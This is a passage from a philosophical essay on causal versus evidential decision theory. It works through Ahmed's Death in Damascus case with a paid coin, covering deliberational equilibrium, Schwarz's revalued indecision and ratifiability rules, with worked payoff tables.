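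One could reply that it isn't CDT's fault if the man lacks a useful ability. Christopher Meacham examines a similar excuse in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009). Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that when agents come to disaster because they cannot commit themselves to a plan, this inability is to blame, not standard decision theory. Meacham compares their argument with earlier attempts to excuse a theory because the agent lacked mixed acts, and he thinks the two have similar faults. Armendt is somewhere in between. He regards a ban or a penalty on mixing as an outside restriction on the agent, but he also warns against "solving" a problem by adding an option to it and then solving the new problem.

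Armendt's warning applies to Ahmed's case. If the man cannot randomize for free, he still has to decide whether to pay the merchant. Telling him that he wouldn't need the merchant if he could randomize for free doesn't help him.

### Four possible Deaths

We can now separate two questions about Death: whether he can predict the merchant's coin, and whether he can predict how the man's indecision will end. The post *Dicing with death* works through the four combinations, assuming that Death is always right about whatever he can predict. It gives these average payoffs to people who follow each theory:

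| Can Death predict the coin? | Can Death predict how indecision ends? | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Yes | No | 5 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The post counts two of these cases against EDT and one against CDT, and calls the last a draw. Harper's assumption corresponds to the top row. Ahmed's result holds only if Death can predict how indecision ends but can't predict the coin.

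The CDT column assumes that CDT leaves the man undecided between the cities and that something other than deliberation then determines which one he goes to. The post later questions this for a Death who can predict which city that will be, by giving indecision a lower value than usual.

The EDT column also rests on assumptions. When Death can predict neither the coin nor the end of indecision, a follower of EDT who can perform a free mixed act expects 5 from it and 5 − *d* from the coin. She will therefore mix for free and do exactly as well as the follower of CDT. The post finds a difference between them only because it leaves free mixing off her list of options.

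The score of 0 in the next row is more doubtful. Death can predict the coin here, so EDT values the coin at −*d*. EDT values a foreseen decision at 0, whether it is to go to Aleppo or to stay. The follower of EDT therefore faces a tie between the cities, just as the follower of CDT does. The post points out that EDT *allows* her to decide on Aleppo, and she dies if Death foresees that decision. But EDT doesn't require her to decide in a way that Death foresees. If she breaks her tie in the same unforeseen way as the follower of CDT, she also survives half the time. And if she can choose to mix for free, EDT recommends it, since this is worth 5.

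The post makes a smaller slip in the case where Death can predict everything. It says that EDT allows any choice there, but EDT rules out the coin, because a coin that Death can predict is worth −*d*. Correcting this leaves the score at 0.

If we give both theories the same free options, they do equally well in the two cases that seemed to count against EDT. They differ only in Ahmed's case.

It doesn't require a perfect Death, however. Suppose Death foresees how a free mixed act will turn out in a fraction *t* of cases, and foresees the merchant's coin in a fraction *c* of cases. When he can't foresee the result, he is right half the time. EDT then gives

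- V(free mixed act) = 5(1 − *t*)
- V(coin) = 5(1 − *c*) − *d*

If Death is at least as good at foreseeing a direct choice as a free mixed act, EDT recommends the coin when

$$5(t-c)>d$$

If the fee is 0.1 and Death can never foresee the paid coin, the coin is worth more than free mixing whenever *t*, the share of free tosses Death can foresee, is above 0.02. For example, if Death can foresee three free tosses in a hundred and has to guess the other 97, free mixing is worth 4.85 and the coin 4.9, but an agent who follows CDT still won't pay for the coin. So a causal decision theorist who answers Ahmed's objection by appealing to free randomization has to claim that Death can almost never foresee the result.

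### Can Death foresee how a tie breaks?

Lu makes roughly this claim. He asks how Death could have predicted where the man will go from the tie if the man can't predict it himself. He considers two explanations of Death's powers and finds that both fail, so he suspects that nobody could coherently believe they were in Ahmed's case.

On the *Regression Hypothesis*, Death is a statistician with unlimited computing power. He fits many models to the man's past behaviour and uses the one that fits best, together with what he knows about people in general. Lu objects that the past is no guide here. The man may have visited Aleppo every Monday of his life, but meeting Death on a Sunday changes what he will do the next day, just as a change in a market's structure can make a financial model fail even if it fitted all the old data. Death also cannot have records of this man in this predicament. If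 the man had been in it before, he would probably be dead, and if he had survived it many times, he should not think that Death predicts well.

But the man's evidence about Death can also come from other people's encounters. If a thousand strangers have met Death in Damascus and 990 of them died, he has good reason to think that Death is reliable, even if he has never met Death before. Lu allows Death to use knowledge of people in general, but leaves for a separate debate which people are a fair comparison.

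A statistical Death faces a slightly different difficulty from the one Lu raises. Suppose that 70 per cent of people in this situation stay in Damascus, and that Death writes "Damascus" for everyone. He is right 70 per cent of the time, but a man who knows his method can go to Aleppo and live. The man in Ahmed's case has to believe that Death will probably be in Aleppo if he goes there and in Damascus if he stays. Death's statistics therefore have to distinguish the people who will leave from those who will stay, using signs that the man can't read in himself. Otherwise he could work out the prediction and go to the other city. Doing this from a record of past behaviour is much harder with 99 per cent reliability than with 52 per cent, which is enough for EDT to recommend paying a fee of 0.1.

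Under the *Simulation Hypothesis*, Death knows the man's beliefs and desires and runs the same decision procedure on them. Lu accepts that this would explain a predictor in Newcomb's problem, because simulating a follower of CDT gives a definite answer, to take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, Death can follow the man's reasoning to the tie at *x* = 0.5, but Lu argues that Death cannot predict where he will go even from a perfect simulation of his deliberation.

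This is true of a simulation that copies only the man's reasons. But something makes him leave by one gate rather than the other, and Death might copy that too. If the process that breaks the tie is deterministic, a simulation that includes it will break the tie the same way.

Soares and Levinstein rely on this possibility in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They assume that a CDT follower who reaches the tie will settle it with a mental coin weighted to match her credences, partly because her credences should be well calibrated. If she regularly expected to stay about half the time but stayed 90 per cent of the time, she would be ignoring evidence about herself. They call the mental coin *pseudo-random* because she can find no pattern in how it lands beyond its bias, but Death knows how it will land. She stays about half the time and flees the other half, and dies either way. Rhinehart's coin,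 in contrast, is truly indeterministic.

Computer programs often use pseudo-random numbers, which they calculate from a starting number called the seed. Someone who sees only the numbers may do no better than chance at guessing the next one, but someone with a copy of the program and the seed can calculate the whole sequence. Neither copying nor computing power would help predict Rhinehart's coin.

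Lu therefore moves too quickly from what the man can't predict to what Death can't predict. Zollman distinguishes the two in his own discussion of Death in Damascus. The man benefits from Death's uncertainty about where he will go. If he could be sure of going to Aleppo without Death foreseeing it, that would serve him as well as a coin. By the same reasoning, his own uncertainty doesn't protect him if Death doesn't share it.

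Death might not need a simulation. Weirich's predictor relies on a disposition, a psychological state that causes the choice. For example, the man might always settle ties in favour of the place where he last slept well. Death could know this weeks in advance without following any of the man's reasoning, as long as Death also knew where he would be sleeping. The man must not know about this habit, or he would have a good idea of where he was going and the tie would be broken.

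All of these replies depend on facts about the world. Death makes his entry weeks ahead, so he has to foresee the man's tie-breaking process and anything that might affect it in the meantime, such as a bad night's sleep or a noise in the street. If the man uses his own penny, Death has to foresee how it will fall, which depends on the man's thumb and the air. If brains magnify truly random events into different choices, even Death will be unable to predict some of this. But nearly all of it would have to be unpredictable to bring *t* down to 0.02. Whether that is so is an empirical question about brains and pennies, and a man can coherently believe that it isn't.

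Lu's stronger objection is that Ahmed's set-up takes away the man's other means of randomizing. The case works only if the merchant is the only convenient source of true chance. If the man had a Geiger counter, he could use its next click to decide, and EDT as well as CDT would imply that he should keep his money.

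## Whether deliberation that reaches equilibrium buys the coin

Suppose that the merchant does have the only coin Death cannot foresee. A causal decision theorist can still object that Ahmed's proof uses the man's beliefs at one moment, although they change as he deliberates. The proof covers every value of *q*, so no such change can make the coin the act with the highest U. But his reasoning cannot settle on either city, and one might hope that it can settle on the coin. We need a model of how he deliberates to find out whether it can.

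### Skyrms's model of deliberation

The standard model comes from Skyrms (1990), in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. As Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, explains it, the agent at each stage has a *state of indecision*, which is a probability for each of the acts she is considering. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the man's credences that he will go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus and buy the coin. They add up to 1. The *status quo* is the expected utility of being in that state:

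$$U(\text{status quo})=a\,U(\text{Aleppo})+b\,U(\text{Damascus})+c\,U(\text{coin})$$

He compares each act with the status quo and adjusts his credences about what he will do by some rule. Skyrms requires only that the rule *seeks the good*, meaning that it raises the probability of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and that it raises the total probability of all the better acts. The new credences change his credences about Death, which changes the expected utilities, and he repeats the process. A deliberational equilibrium is a state that this process leaves unchanged. Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, notes that every rule that seeks the good has the same equilibria, which are the states in which no act is better than the status quo.

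An agent might shift her credences gradually instead of becoming certain at once that she will do whatever looks best. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, finds this plausible when the agent treats an act's present expected utility as her best estimate of what it will be when she has finished deliberating. If an act looks best now, she has a reason to lean towards it but not yet to settle on it.

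One of the rules that Skyrms studied is the Darwin rule, which he took from models of evolution:

$$P_{n+1}(X)=P_n(X)\,\frac{U_n(X)}{U_n(\text{status quo})}$$

An act that is 10 per cent better than the status quo gains 10 per cent in probability.

To run the rule on Ahmed's case, suppose that Death is never wrong about a direct choice, and that he picks a city at random if he foresees that the man will buy the coin. Then *q*, the man's credence that Death is in Damascus, is *b* + *c*/2. Let the man start with credences of 0.2 for Aleppo, 0.5 for Damascus and 0.3 for the coin, so that *q* is 0.65. Aleppo is worth 6.5, Damascus 3.5 and the coin 4.9, and the status quo is

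0.2 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 4.9 = 4.52

His credence in going to Aleppo therefore rises to 0.2 × 6.5/4.52, or about 0.288. The coin is worth 4.9 throughout.

| Step | Aleppo (*a*) | Damascus (*b*) | Coin (*c*) | *q* | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 6.50 | 3.50 | 4.52 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.387 | 0.325 | 0.550 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 4.92 |
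| 2 | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.324 | 0.516 | 5.16 | 4.84 | 4.96 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.345 | 0.320 | 0.505 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 4.97 |
| 4 | 0.340 | 0.344 | 0.316 | 0.502 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| 50 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.154 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| 200 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.009 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In the first step the man becomes *more* inclined to buy the coin, because its value of 4.9 is higher than the status quo's 4.52. The status quo is low because he leans towards Damascus while thinking that Death is probably there. His growing inclination towards Aleppo corrects that mistake and raises the status quo to 4.92 by step 1. This is slightly above the coin, and from then on he becomes less and less inclined to buy.

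The two cities reach a tie within a few steps, without the wild swings one might expect in an unstable problem. Armendt likewise finds that rules that work continuously take the man to the tie without oscillation in the original Death in Damascus. Eliminating the coin takes far longer, because once the cities are tied, the odds that he will buy it fall by only 2 per cent at each step. Harper complains about similar slowness in another example, where the Darwin rule moves slowly towards an answer although the later stages give the agent no new information. He thinks a rational deliberator would take a short cut. The man in Damascus could take one too, since he can prove at the outset that the coin never has the highest U.

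### The only equilibrium gives the coin no chance

The table follows one starting point, but the result is general. In equilibrium, no act has a higher expected utility than the status quo, whose expected utility is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by the man's credences. An average can equal its highest value only if the lower values have no weight, so in equilibrium he gives positive credence only to acts that tie for the highest expected utility.

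One city is always worth at least 5 and the coin is worth 5 − *d*, so the coin never ties for the highest value and *c* must be 0. As in the problem without the coin, being certain of either city makes the other worth 10, so he must give some credence to each. This requires the cities to tie, so *q* is one half. With no credence in the coin, *q* equals *b*, so the only equilibrium is one half Aleppo, one half Damascus and zero for the coin.

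The result depends little on the simplifying assumptions. If Death always waited in Damascus for people who buy coins, the argument that *c* is 0 and the equilibrium would be the same. If he foresees direct choices with a reliability of 0.99, *q* is still one half only when the man is evenly divided. In the version where the journey lowers the payoff by 1, Khan reports that the deliberative forms of CDT settle on a 0.474 chance of fleeing. With her payoffs, the cities tie at *q* = 0.55, which at a reliability of 0.99 implies a chance of about 0.449. Whichever figure is right, each city is worth about 4.5 at the tie, while a fair coin with a fee of 0.1 is worth 4.4 whatever *q* is, so the man still gives the coin no credence.

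The fee matters because without it the coin would be worth 5 and would tie with the cities at *q* = ½. Every state in which the man is equally inclined to the two cities would then be an equilibrium, including the one in which he is certain to use the coin. Even a tiny fee removes all of these equilibria except the one in which the coin has probability zero.

The Darwin rule appears to allow an exception. It multiplies the old credence in each act, so a credence that starts at zero stays there, as Huttegger points out about a similar rule. A man who begins certain that he will buy the coin therefore remains certain, although each city is worth 5 to him and the status quo is only 4.9. But a man who began certain that he would go to Aleppo would also remain certain, and would keep riding towards Death, so this defect in the rule doesn't support buying the coin. At such points the Darwin rule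 doesn't seek the good, because it fails to raise the total probability of the acts that are better than the status quo.

Skyrms's other main rule, which adapts a construction by John Nash, doesn't have this defect. It uses what Pacuit calls an act's *covetability*, the amount by which the act beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The man adds each act's covetability to its old probability, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. If he starts out certain that he will buy, each city has a covetability of 0.1, and his credence in buying drops to 1/1.2, or about 0.83. As long as the two cities stay equally probable, that credence is 5/(5 + *n*) after *n* steps, so it reaches one half after 5 steps and one tenth after 45.

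So adding equilibrium to CDT does not by itself justify buying the coin. The causal decision theorist already had a reason to refuse, because at every moment some other act has a higher U than buying. Now he has a second, because if he deliberates to equilibrium he becomes certain that he won't buy.

### What a man at equilibrium may do

The philosophers who use this model agree about which equilibrium deliberation leads to, but disagree about what the man ought to do once he reaches it and whether he has to reach it.

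Arntzenius (2007) takes the most demanding view in *No Regrets*. He starts from a maxim, named after Edith Piaf's song: if you decide rationally, you shouldn't be able to see regret coming. An ordinary causal decision theorist breaks this maxim in unstable cases. In one of Arntzenius's examples, Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is fairly sure he is not one himself. Pushing has a higher U until he decides to push. He then concludes that he is probably a psychopath and wishes he had decided otherwise.

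Arntzenius's solution is to require equilibrium. Johnny should finish his deliberation with a credence of about one tenth that he will push. (Arntzenius gives 1/11, but the payoffs and probabilities in his example make it 10/99.) Arntzenius calls this a *mixed decision*, meaning a set of credences about one's own acts at the end of a rational deliberation. It is not a decision to let chance choose, since people rarely have a suitable chance device in their heads, and if they did, each setting of the device would be a further act to consider.

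It follows that his theory evaluates these credences and not the acts, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". For the man in Damascus, the rational credences are one half for going to each city and zero for buying the coin. The theory doesn't directly imply that buying the coin is irrational, but a man who bought it would be doing something he should have been certain he wouldn't do. If Death can foresee which city the man ends up in, a man with the rational credences should expect to die there.

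Arntzenius adds that an agent with several equilibria should be in one that no other equilibrium beats. This gives no reason to buy the coin either, because there is only one equilibrium if the coin has a fee, and all the equilibria are worth 5 if it is free.

James Joyce's *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) reaches the same equilibrium through a rule about evidence. As Armendt presents it, an agent must use all the free information that bears on her choice before she chooses. In an unstable problem, deliberating supplies such information until she reaches equilibrium, so she should act only on the expected utilities she has there. She may then pick any of the tied acts. Joyce also allows that some acts may be ruled out at equilibrium because their expected utility is too low. Buying the coin is such an act, since its expected utility is 4.9 and the other two acts have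 5 each. The man may therefore go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, but he may not buy the coin.

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's approach depends in many cases on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. The choice between the two approaches doesn't affect whether the agent buys the coin, because neither includes buying it in the equilibrium.

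Armendt doesn't require equilibrium, because he lets the man act on whatever beliefs he has when his deliberation stops. Deliberating takes time and effort, and a man who stops at *q* = 0.7 because he needs to hire a camel is right to go to Aleppo. If he reaches the tie, he can pick. Armendt even recommends that people who recognise an unstable problem "just pick" without working out the equilibrium. He notes that in problems with many options this short cut may need another rule to exclude options that don't survive at equilibrium. The short cut already needs such a rule in Ahmed's case, which has only three options. Without it, the man might pick the coin, which would be a mistake on both Armendt's and Joyce's views.

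A man who picks Aleppo will have reason to regret it as soon as he sets off. Arntzenius counts such foreseeable regret against a choice, while Armendt and Joyce think even a rational person sometimes can't avoid it.

Armendt has a good reply to a well-known objection to CDT by Andy Egan, and the coin shows how widely that reply applies. In Egan's example, Mary can shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She thinks that she would hit. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that also makes them miss, so deciding to shoot is evidence that she would miss. Egan's intuition is that shooting is irrational, and he objects that CDT recommends it. Armendt answers that CDT recommends shooting only on Mary's initial beliefs. Once she expects to shoot, she believes that she has the lesion, and CDT then recommends not shooting. Armendt suggests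 that we get Egan's intuition by stopping after one step of deliberation.

A defender of CDT can't explain the intuition about the coin in this way. CDT doesn't recommend buying the coin at any step of deliberation, so stopping early can't have misled anyone into thinking that the man should buy it. If the intuition is mistaken, it must be for some other reason.

### When Death foresees how indecision ends

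In the post *Dicing with death*, Wolfgang Schwarz says he thinks this reasoning gives the undecided state the wrong value. It values the status quo at the tie at 5, the average of two cities worth 5 each. But Ahmed's Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end, so a man evenly divided between the cities will end up in whichever one Death is in. He is certain to die, so Schwarz gives his state a value of 0.

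Schwarz motivates the change with a simpler example, in which being undecided causes severe pain. The undecided state is then worse than the average of the acts it might lead to, and any sensible model has to account for that. He thinks Death's foresight can create a similar difference in value between the state and the average.

To apply this to any state of mind, write *W* for its revised value. With credence *c* the man ends up buying the coin, which is worth 5 − *d*. Otherwise he ends up in a city with Death, which is worth 0. So

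$$W=(5-d)\,c$$

| State of mind | *W*, with *d* = 0.1 | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | U(coin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Evenly divided between the cities | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 Aleppo, 0.5 Damascus, 0.3 coin | 1.47 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Certain of the coin | 4.9 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |

No state of mind is worth more than 4.9, and one of the cities is always worth at least 5, so some act is always better than the state the man is in, and no equilibrium exists. When he is evenly divided, all three acts look better than remaining as he is. When he is certain that he will buy the coin, he would gain 0.1 by going straight to a city and keeping the fee. Removing the merchant doesn't restore the equilibrium, since every state is then worth 0 and one of the cities still looks better.

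This can happen even if Death is an imperfect predictor. If he has probability *r* of correctly predicting how the man's indecision will end, the evenly divided state is worth 10(1 − *r*), which is less than 5 whenever *r* is above one half. The old equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium only if Death can do no better than guess.

Arntzenius claims that an equilibrium always exists under mild assumptions, so either he or Schwarz might seem to be mistaken. He uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which implies that any continuous rule for revising credences over finitely many acts and situations leaves at least one set of credences unchanged. He excludes predictors who respond discontinuously to the agent's credences, such as one who pays her only if she isn't certain what she will do. That exclusion doesn't cover Schwarz's case, because *W* varies smoothly with *c*.

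The theorem still holds there, but it no longer guarantees what we want. If the man applies the Nash rule with *W* as the status quo, his credences stop changing at about 0.337 for each city and 0.327 for the coin. In that state *W* is only 1.6, and all three acts are far better than the status quo. The credences stay the same because the rule pushes all three up at once and they have to add up to 1. This can't happen when the status quo is the average of the acts' expected utilities, since the acts can't all be better than their own average. When the status quo differs from that average, the man's credences can stop changing in a state that he has every reason to leave.

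### Ranking the states that remain

If no state is an equilibrium, every decision and every state of indecision may be wrong, though this seems odd to Schwarz. He also considers that decision theory may give no answer here, or may need a further rule for choosing between states that aren't equilibria. At the very least, he thinks, some of these states are better than others. Measured by *W*, the best is the one with the highest *c*, which is deciding to buy the coin. That is worth 4.9, whereas deciding on either city is worth 0.

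If causal decision theorists may use this ranking, a version of their theory recommends paying for the coin, and Ahmed's first premise is false. Whether they may use it depends on two steps, and the first is easier to defend than the second.

The first step is to value the undecided state at 0, which CDT's formula supports. The man doesn't control which way his indecision would end, so that fact belongs among the states of the world, along with Death's location. If Death has foreseen it, an evenly divided man faces two possibilities. Either his indecision would end in Aleppo and Death is there, or it would end in Damascus and Death is there. Remaining undecided is worth 0 in both, so its causal expected utility is 0. Going straight to Aleppo is worth 0 in the first and 10 in the second, so its causal expected utility is 5. The figure of 5 for the undecided state comes from treating the end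 of his indecision as independent of Death's entry, which it is not in Ahmed's case.

The same reasoning corrects the value of tossing a free penny when Death can foresee how it will land. CDT values the toss at 5 only while the man thinks how the penny lands is independent of the entry. Once he is sure he will toss it, he should think Death is wherever the penny would send him, so CDT values the toss at 0.

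The second step ranks the states that aren't equilibria by their value. The value of being certain of an act is what the man can expect given that he performs it, which is also the value EDT assigns to the act. The ranking therefore puts the coin first at exactly the fees and reliabilities at which EDT recommends it. If Death predicts perfectly, EDT recommends the coin at any fee below 5.

That last consequence fits badly with Schwarz's own view of large fees. In his example, the man must give up both arms to use the coin. If he is confident that he will use it, he should think that he has a fair chance of surviving in Aleppo with his arms, so using the coin no longer looks like the best idea. Schwarz suggests that we may favor the coin because we assume that some option has to be rational, and Aleppo and Damascus clearly aren't. This is a good diagnosis if nothing is rational in such cases,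 but it also counts against the ranking, on which the man should give up his arms as long as he values them at less than 5.

The ranking differs from EDT in that the man uses it only when there is no equilibrium. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, being certain of taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and being certain of taking both is worth $1,000. The ranking alone would favour taking one box. But taking both boxes is an equilibrium, so he doesn't use the ranking.

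This restriction isn't enough to keep the theory causal. In Soares and Levinstein's Death on Olympus, wherever Death is, climbing the mountain is worse than going to either city. Suppose again that Death foresees how indecision ends. If *o* is the man's credence that he will climb, his state of mind is worth 500*o*, because he gets 500 on Olympus and nothing in a city. One of the cities is always worth at least 500 + 500*o*, which is more, so there is no equilibrium here either. The ranking therefore applies, and it puts climbing Olympus first, at 500 against 0. The theory then recommends an act that is certain to turn out worse than another available act, which contradicts the reasoning that leads causal decision theorists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

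They could add a filter that removes any act that is worse than some other act wherever Death is, and rank only what remains. This removes Olympus and keeps the coin, since the coin beats each city in one of the two cases. But a filter that also compared acts with mixtures would remove the coin, because an even mixture of the two cities is worth 5 wherever Death is and the coin is worth 4.9. The man has some reason to ignore the mixture, because Death can foresee the result of any mixing he does for himself. Even so, the ranking now needs two restrictions, one to rule out taking one box and another to rule out Olympus, and it then orders the remaining acts by EDT's numbers.

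The revised value of indecision therefore improves deliberational CDT, and it shows that the tie at one half was never an equilibrium for a man facing Ahmed's Death. The ranking is better described as EDT used where CDT has no answer. A causal decision theorist could accept this, but she would need a reason why news about the prediction should start to count exactly when deliberation fails to settle. Schwarz doesn't offer one, and he presents the ranking tentatively. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, he is still unsure what to say about such cases, and he wonders whether the right answer would also justify relaxing the requirement that a rational choice be ratifiable.

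## Whether the choice of the coin can be ratified

Before Arntzenius and Joyce turned to equilibrium, some philosophers used a simpler test for unstable choices, which asks whether the agent would still want to do an act once he had decided on it. Richard Jeffrey called an act that passes *ratifiable*. Paying for the merchant's coin fails this test by only the fee, whereas going directly to either city fails it by the whole value of the man's life. This difference matters if causal decision theorists need a rule for choosing among acts that all fail.

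### Jeffrey's test

Jeffrey proposed the test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) to repair EDT. He had come to think that his own version of the theory gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. As Khan explains the idea, an agent should judge her acts by the news value she expects them to have for her once she has made her decision, rather than the news value they have for her now.

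Jeffrey put this informally. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argues that only one formal definition makes sense once we separate the agent's acts from the states she can't influence. Let U(*b* | *a*) be the causal expected utility of an act *b*, calculated with the credences the agent has on the supposition that she does *a*:

$$U(b\mid a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(b,s)$$

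An act *a* is ratifiable if and only if

$$U(a\mid a)\ge U(b\mid a)\quad\text{for every available act } b$$

Supposing that she does *a* affects only what the agent believes about the states. She then holds those beliefs fixed while she compares *a* with the other options, as CDT requires.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, if you have decided to take only the closed box, you believe that it contains $1,000,000. Taking both boxes would then get you $1,001,000, so your decision is not ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, you believe that the closed box is empty. Taking both then gets you $1,000 and taking only the closed box would get you nothing, so taking both is the only ratifiable act.

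Skyrms also points out that U(*a* | *a*) equals V(*a*), the value EDT gives the act, so the test compares an act's evidential value with the causal values of its rivals. An act can fail even if its evidential value is much better than that of every other act.

### The coin misses by the fee

As before, suppose that Death always predicts a direct choice correctly and picks a city at random if he foresees that the man will use the coin. Each row of the table below assumes a different decision by the man. The last column gives the *shortfall*, which is how much worse the man's chosen act is than the best alternative, given that decision.

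| Supposing he has decided on | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | U(coin), with *d* = 0.1 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 10 | 4.9 | 10 |
| Damascus | 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 10 |
| The coin | 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

None of the three acts is ratifiable. A man who has decided on Aleppo thinks that Death is there and wishes he were staying in Damascus, and the reverse is true if he has decided on Damascus. If he has decided on the coin, he thinks that Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would do better to go straight to one of them and keep the fee. The coin falls short of the best alternative only by the fee, which is 0.1. Each direct choice falls short by 10, or by 9.8 if Death's reliability about direct choices is 0.99 instead of 1.

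If the coin were free, it would be worth 5 in the bottom row, the same as the two cities, and it would be the only ratifiable act. Harper tells an agent to choose the ratifiable act with the highest U, so he would have to tell the man to use the coin, even if the man's current *q* were 0.7 and Aleppo looked better by 2. If the coin cost even a thousandth of a unit, it would no longer be ratifiable, and Harper would have no advice to give.

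Even a free coin is ratifiable only because Death is equally likely to go to either city when he foresees that the man will use it. If the man knew that Death favoured Damascus in such cases, then deciding on the coin would give him a reason to go directly to Aleppo. Let *p* be the probability that Death waits in Damascus if he foresees the coin. The better city is then worth 5 + 10|*p* − ½|, and the coin is still worth 5 − *d*, so its shortfall is

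$$d+10\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

| Chance that Death waits in Damascus for coin users (*p*) | Better city, supposing the coin | Coin | Coin's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In the last row the merchant would have to pay the man 5 to make the coin ratifiable. None of this affects the coin's value under EDT.

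### What to do when no act is ratifiable

Harper accepts that his rule gives no recommendation in such cases. A result from Skyrms helps explain why. He proves that if an agent knows she will end up choosing the act with the highest U, and also knows how she would break any tie, she must be certain in advance that she will choose a ratifiable act. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable act, so he cannot know both things about himself. If he doesn't know how he would break a tie, he can still know that he will choose an act with the highest U. But provided he learns nothing else before he chooses, this requires his credences to be exactly one half for each city and zero for the coin.

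But the man has to choose even if none of his options is ratifiable. Skyrms, citing Wlodek Rabinowicz, suggests that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable "may as well forget about ratifiability" and choose the act with the highest current U, even though she expects to regret it. An agent who follows this advice will never choose the coin, because Ahmed proves that one of the cities always has a higher U.

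Andy Egan considered a different fallback in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). As the blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) describes it, you should choose a ratifiable act if one is available and otherwise follow EDT. Egan called this view *lexical ratificationism* and went on to reject it.

The post gives an example in which the fallback helps. Suppose watching television damages your brain if you have a certain condition, and most people who decide to watch have it. Deciding to watch is evidence that watching will harm you, while deciding not to is evidence that you could have watched safely. Neither decision is ratifiable, so you fall back on EDT and leave the television off, which seems right.

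Egan's rule also recommends the coin. No act in Ahmed's case is ratifiable, so the man compares EDT's values, which are 0 for each city and 4.9 for the coin. He will pay any fee below 5, as a follower of EDT would. Unlike a follower of EDT, he takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is ratifiable and so he doesn't compare EDT's values.

Alternatively, he could choose the act with the smallest shortfall. This seems closer to CDT, since the shortfall is a difference between causal expected utilities. The coin's shortfall is 0.1 and each city's is 10, so this rule also recommends the coin. Even if Death always waited in Damascus for coin users, the coin's shortfall would be only 5.1.

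The smallest-shortfall rule recommends the coin even at absurd prices. When Death picks a city at random for coin users, the coin's shortfall equals its fee, so under the rule the man should pay anything below 10. Suppose the merchant asks for 9. After paying, the man has an even chance of ending up with 1 or −9, for an average of −4, which is worse than the 0 he would get from certain death without the fee. The rule recommends paying anyway because it is based only on how much better he could have done, not on how well he can expect to do.

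Other ways of measuring how far an act is from being ratifiable might avoid this. *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (Spencer 2023) objects more generally to "graded ratifiability", which some philosophers have recently adopted to handle both Newcomb problems and unstable ones. Spencer argues that it conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always rationally choose what she knows to be her best option.

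The smallest-shortfall rule appears to conflict with the platitude in Damascus. Suppose the man is nearly certain that he will stay, and so nearly certain that Death is waiting there. Suppose also that he is right and that his belief counts as knowledge. Then he knows that going to Aleppo is his best option, but the rule still recommends the coin, because the shortfalls don't depend on his current *q*. A defender could reply that he would lose this knowledge by deciding to go, since the decision would be evidence that Death is in Aleppo. Egan's rule needs the same defence, because EDT's values don't depend on *q* either.

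### A poor option that is ratifiable

Both rules put ratifiable acts first. Egan's does so explicitly, and the smallest-shortfall rule does so because a ratifiable act has no shortfall. To test this priority, suppose the man can also go to a monastery in the hills. Death will find him there, but only after he has had a last pleasant day, which is worth 1. If Death foresaw that the man would choose the monastery, Death wrote *both* cities in his book.

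| Supposing he has decided on | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | U(coin) | U(monastery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 10 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Damascus | 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 1 |
| The coin | 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 1 |
| The monastery | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |

A man who has decided on the monastery thinks that he would die in either city, so he has no reason to change his mind. The monastery is the only ratifiable option. Both rules now require him to go there and accept 1, when he could have bought the coin and expected 4.9. Before the monastery was an option, both rules required him to buy the coin, and adding the monastery has not made the coin any worse.

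EDT still recommends the coin. Ordinary CDT wouldn't usually recommend the monastery either. If *s* is his credence that Death has both cities covered, one of the cities is worth at least 5(1 − *s*), which is more than 1 unless *s* is at least 0.8.

Harper discusses an example by Skyrms with the same structure. A very good predictor has put money under three shells, and you may take one. If he predicted the first shell, he put 10 cents under it and nothing under the others. If he predicted the second, he put $10 under it and $100 under the third. If he predicted the third, he put $20 under it and $200 under the second. Taking the first shell is the only ratifiable choice among the three, but it gets you 10 cents, and either of the others would almost certainly get you at least $10.

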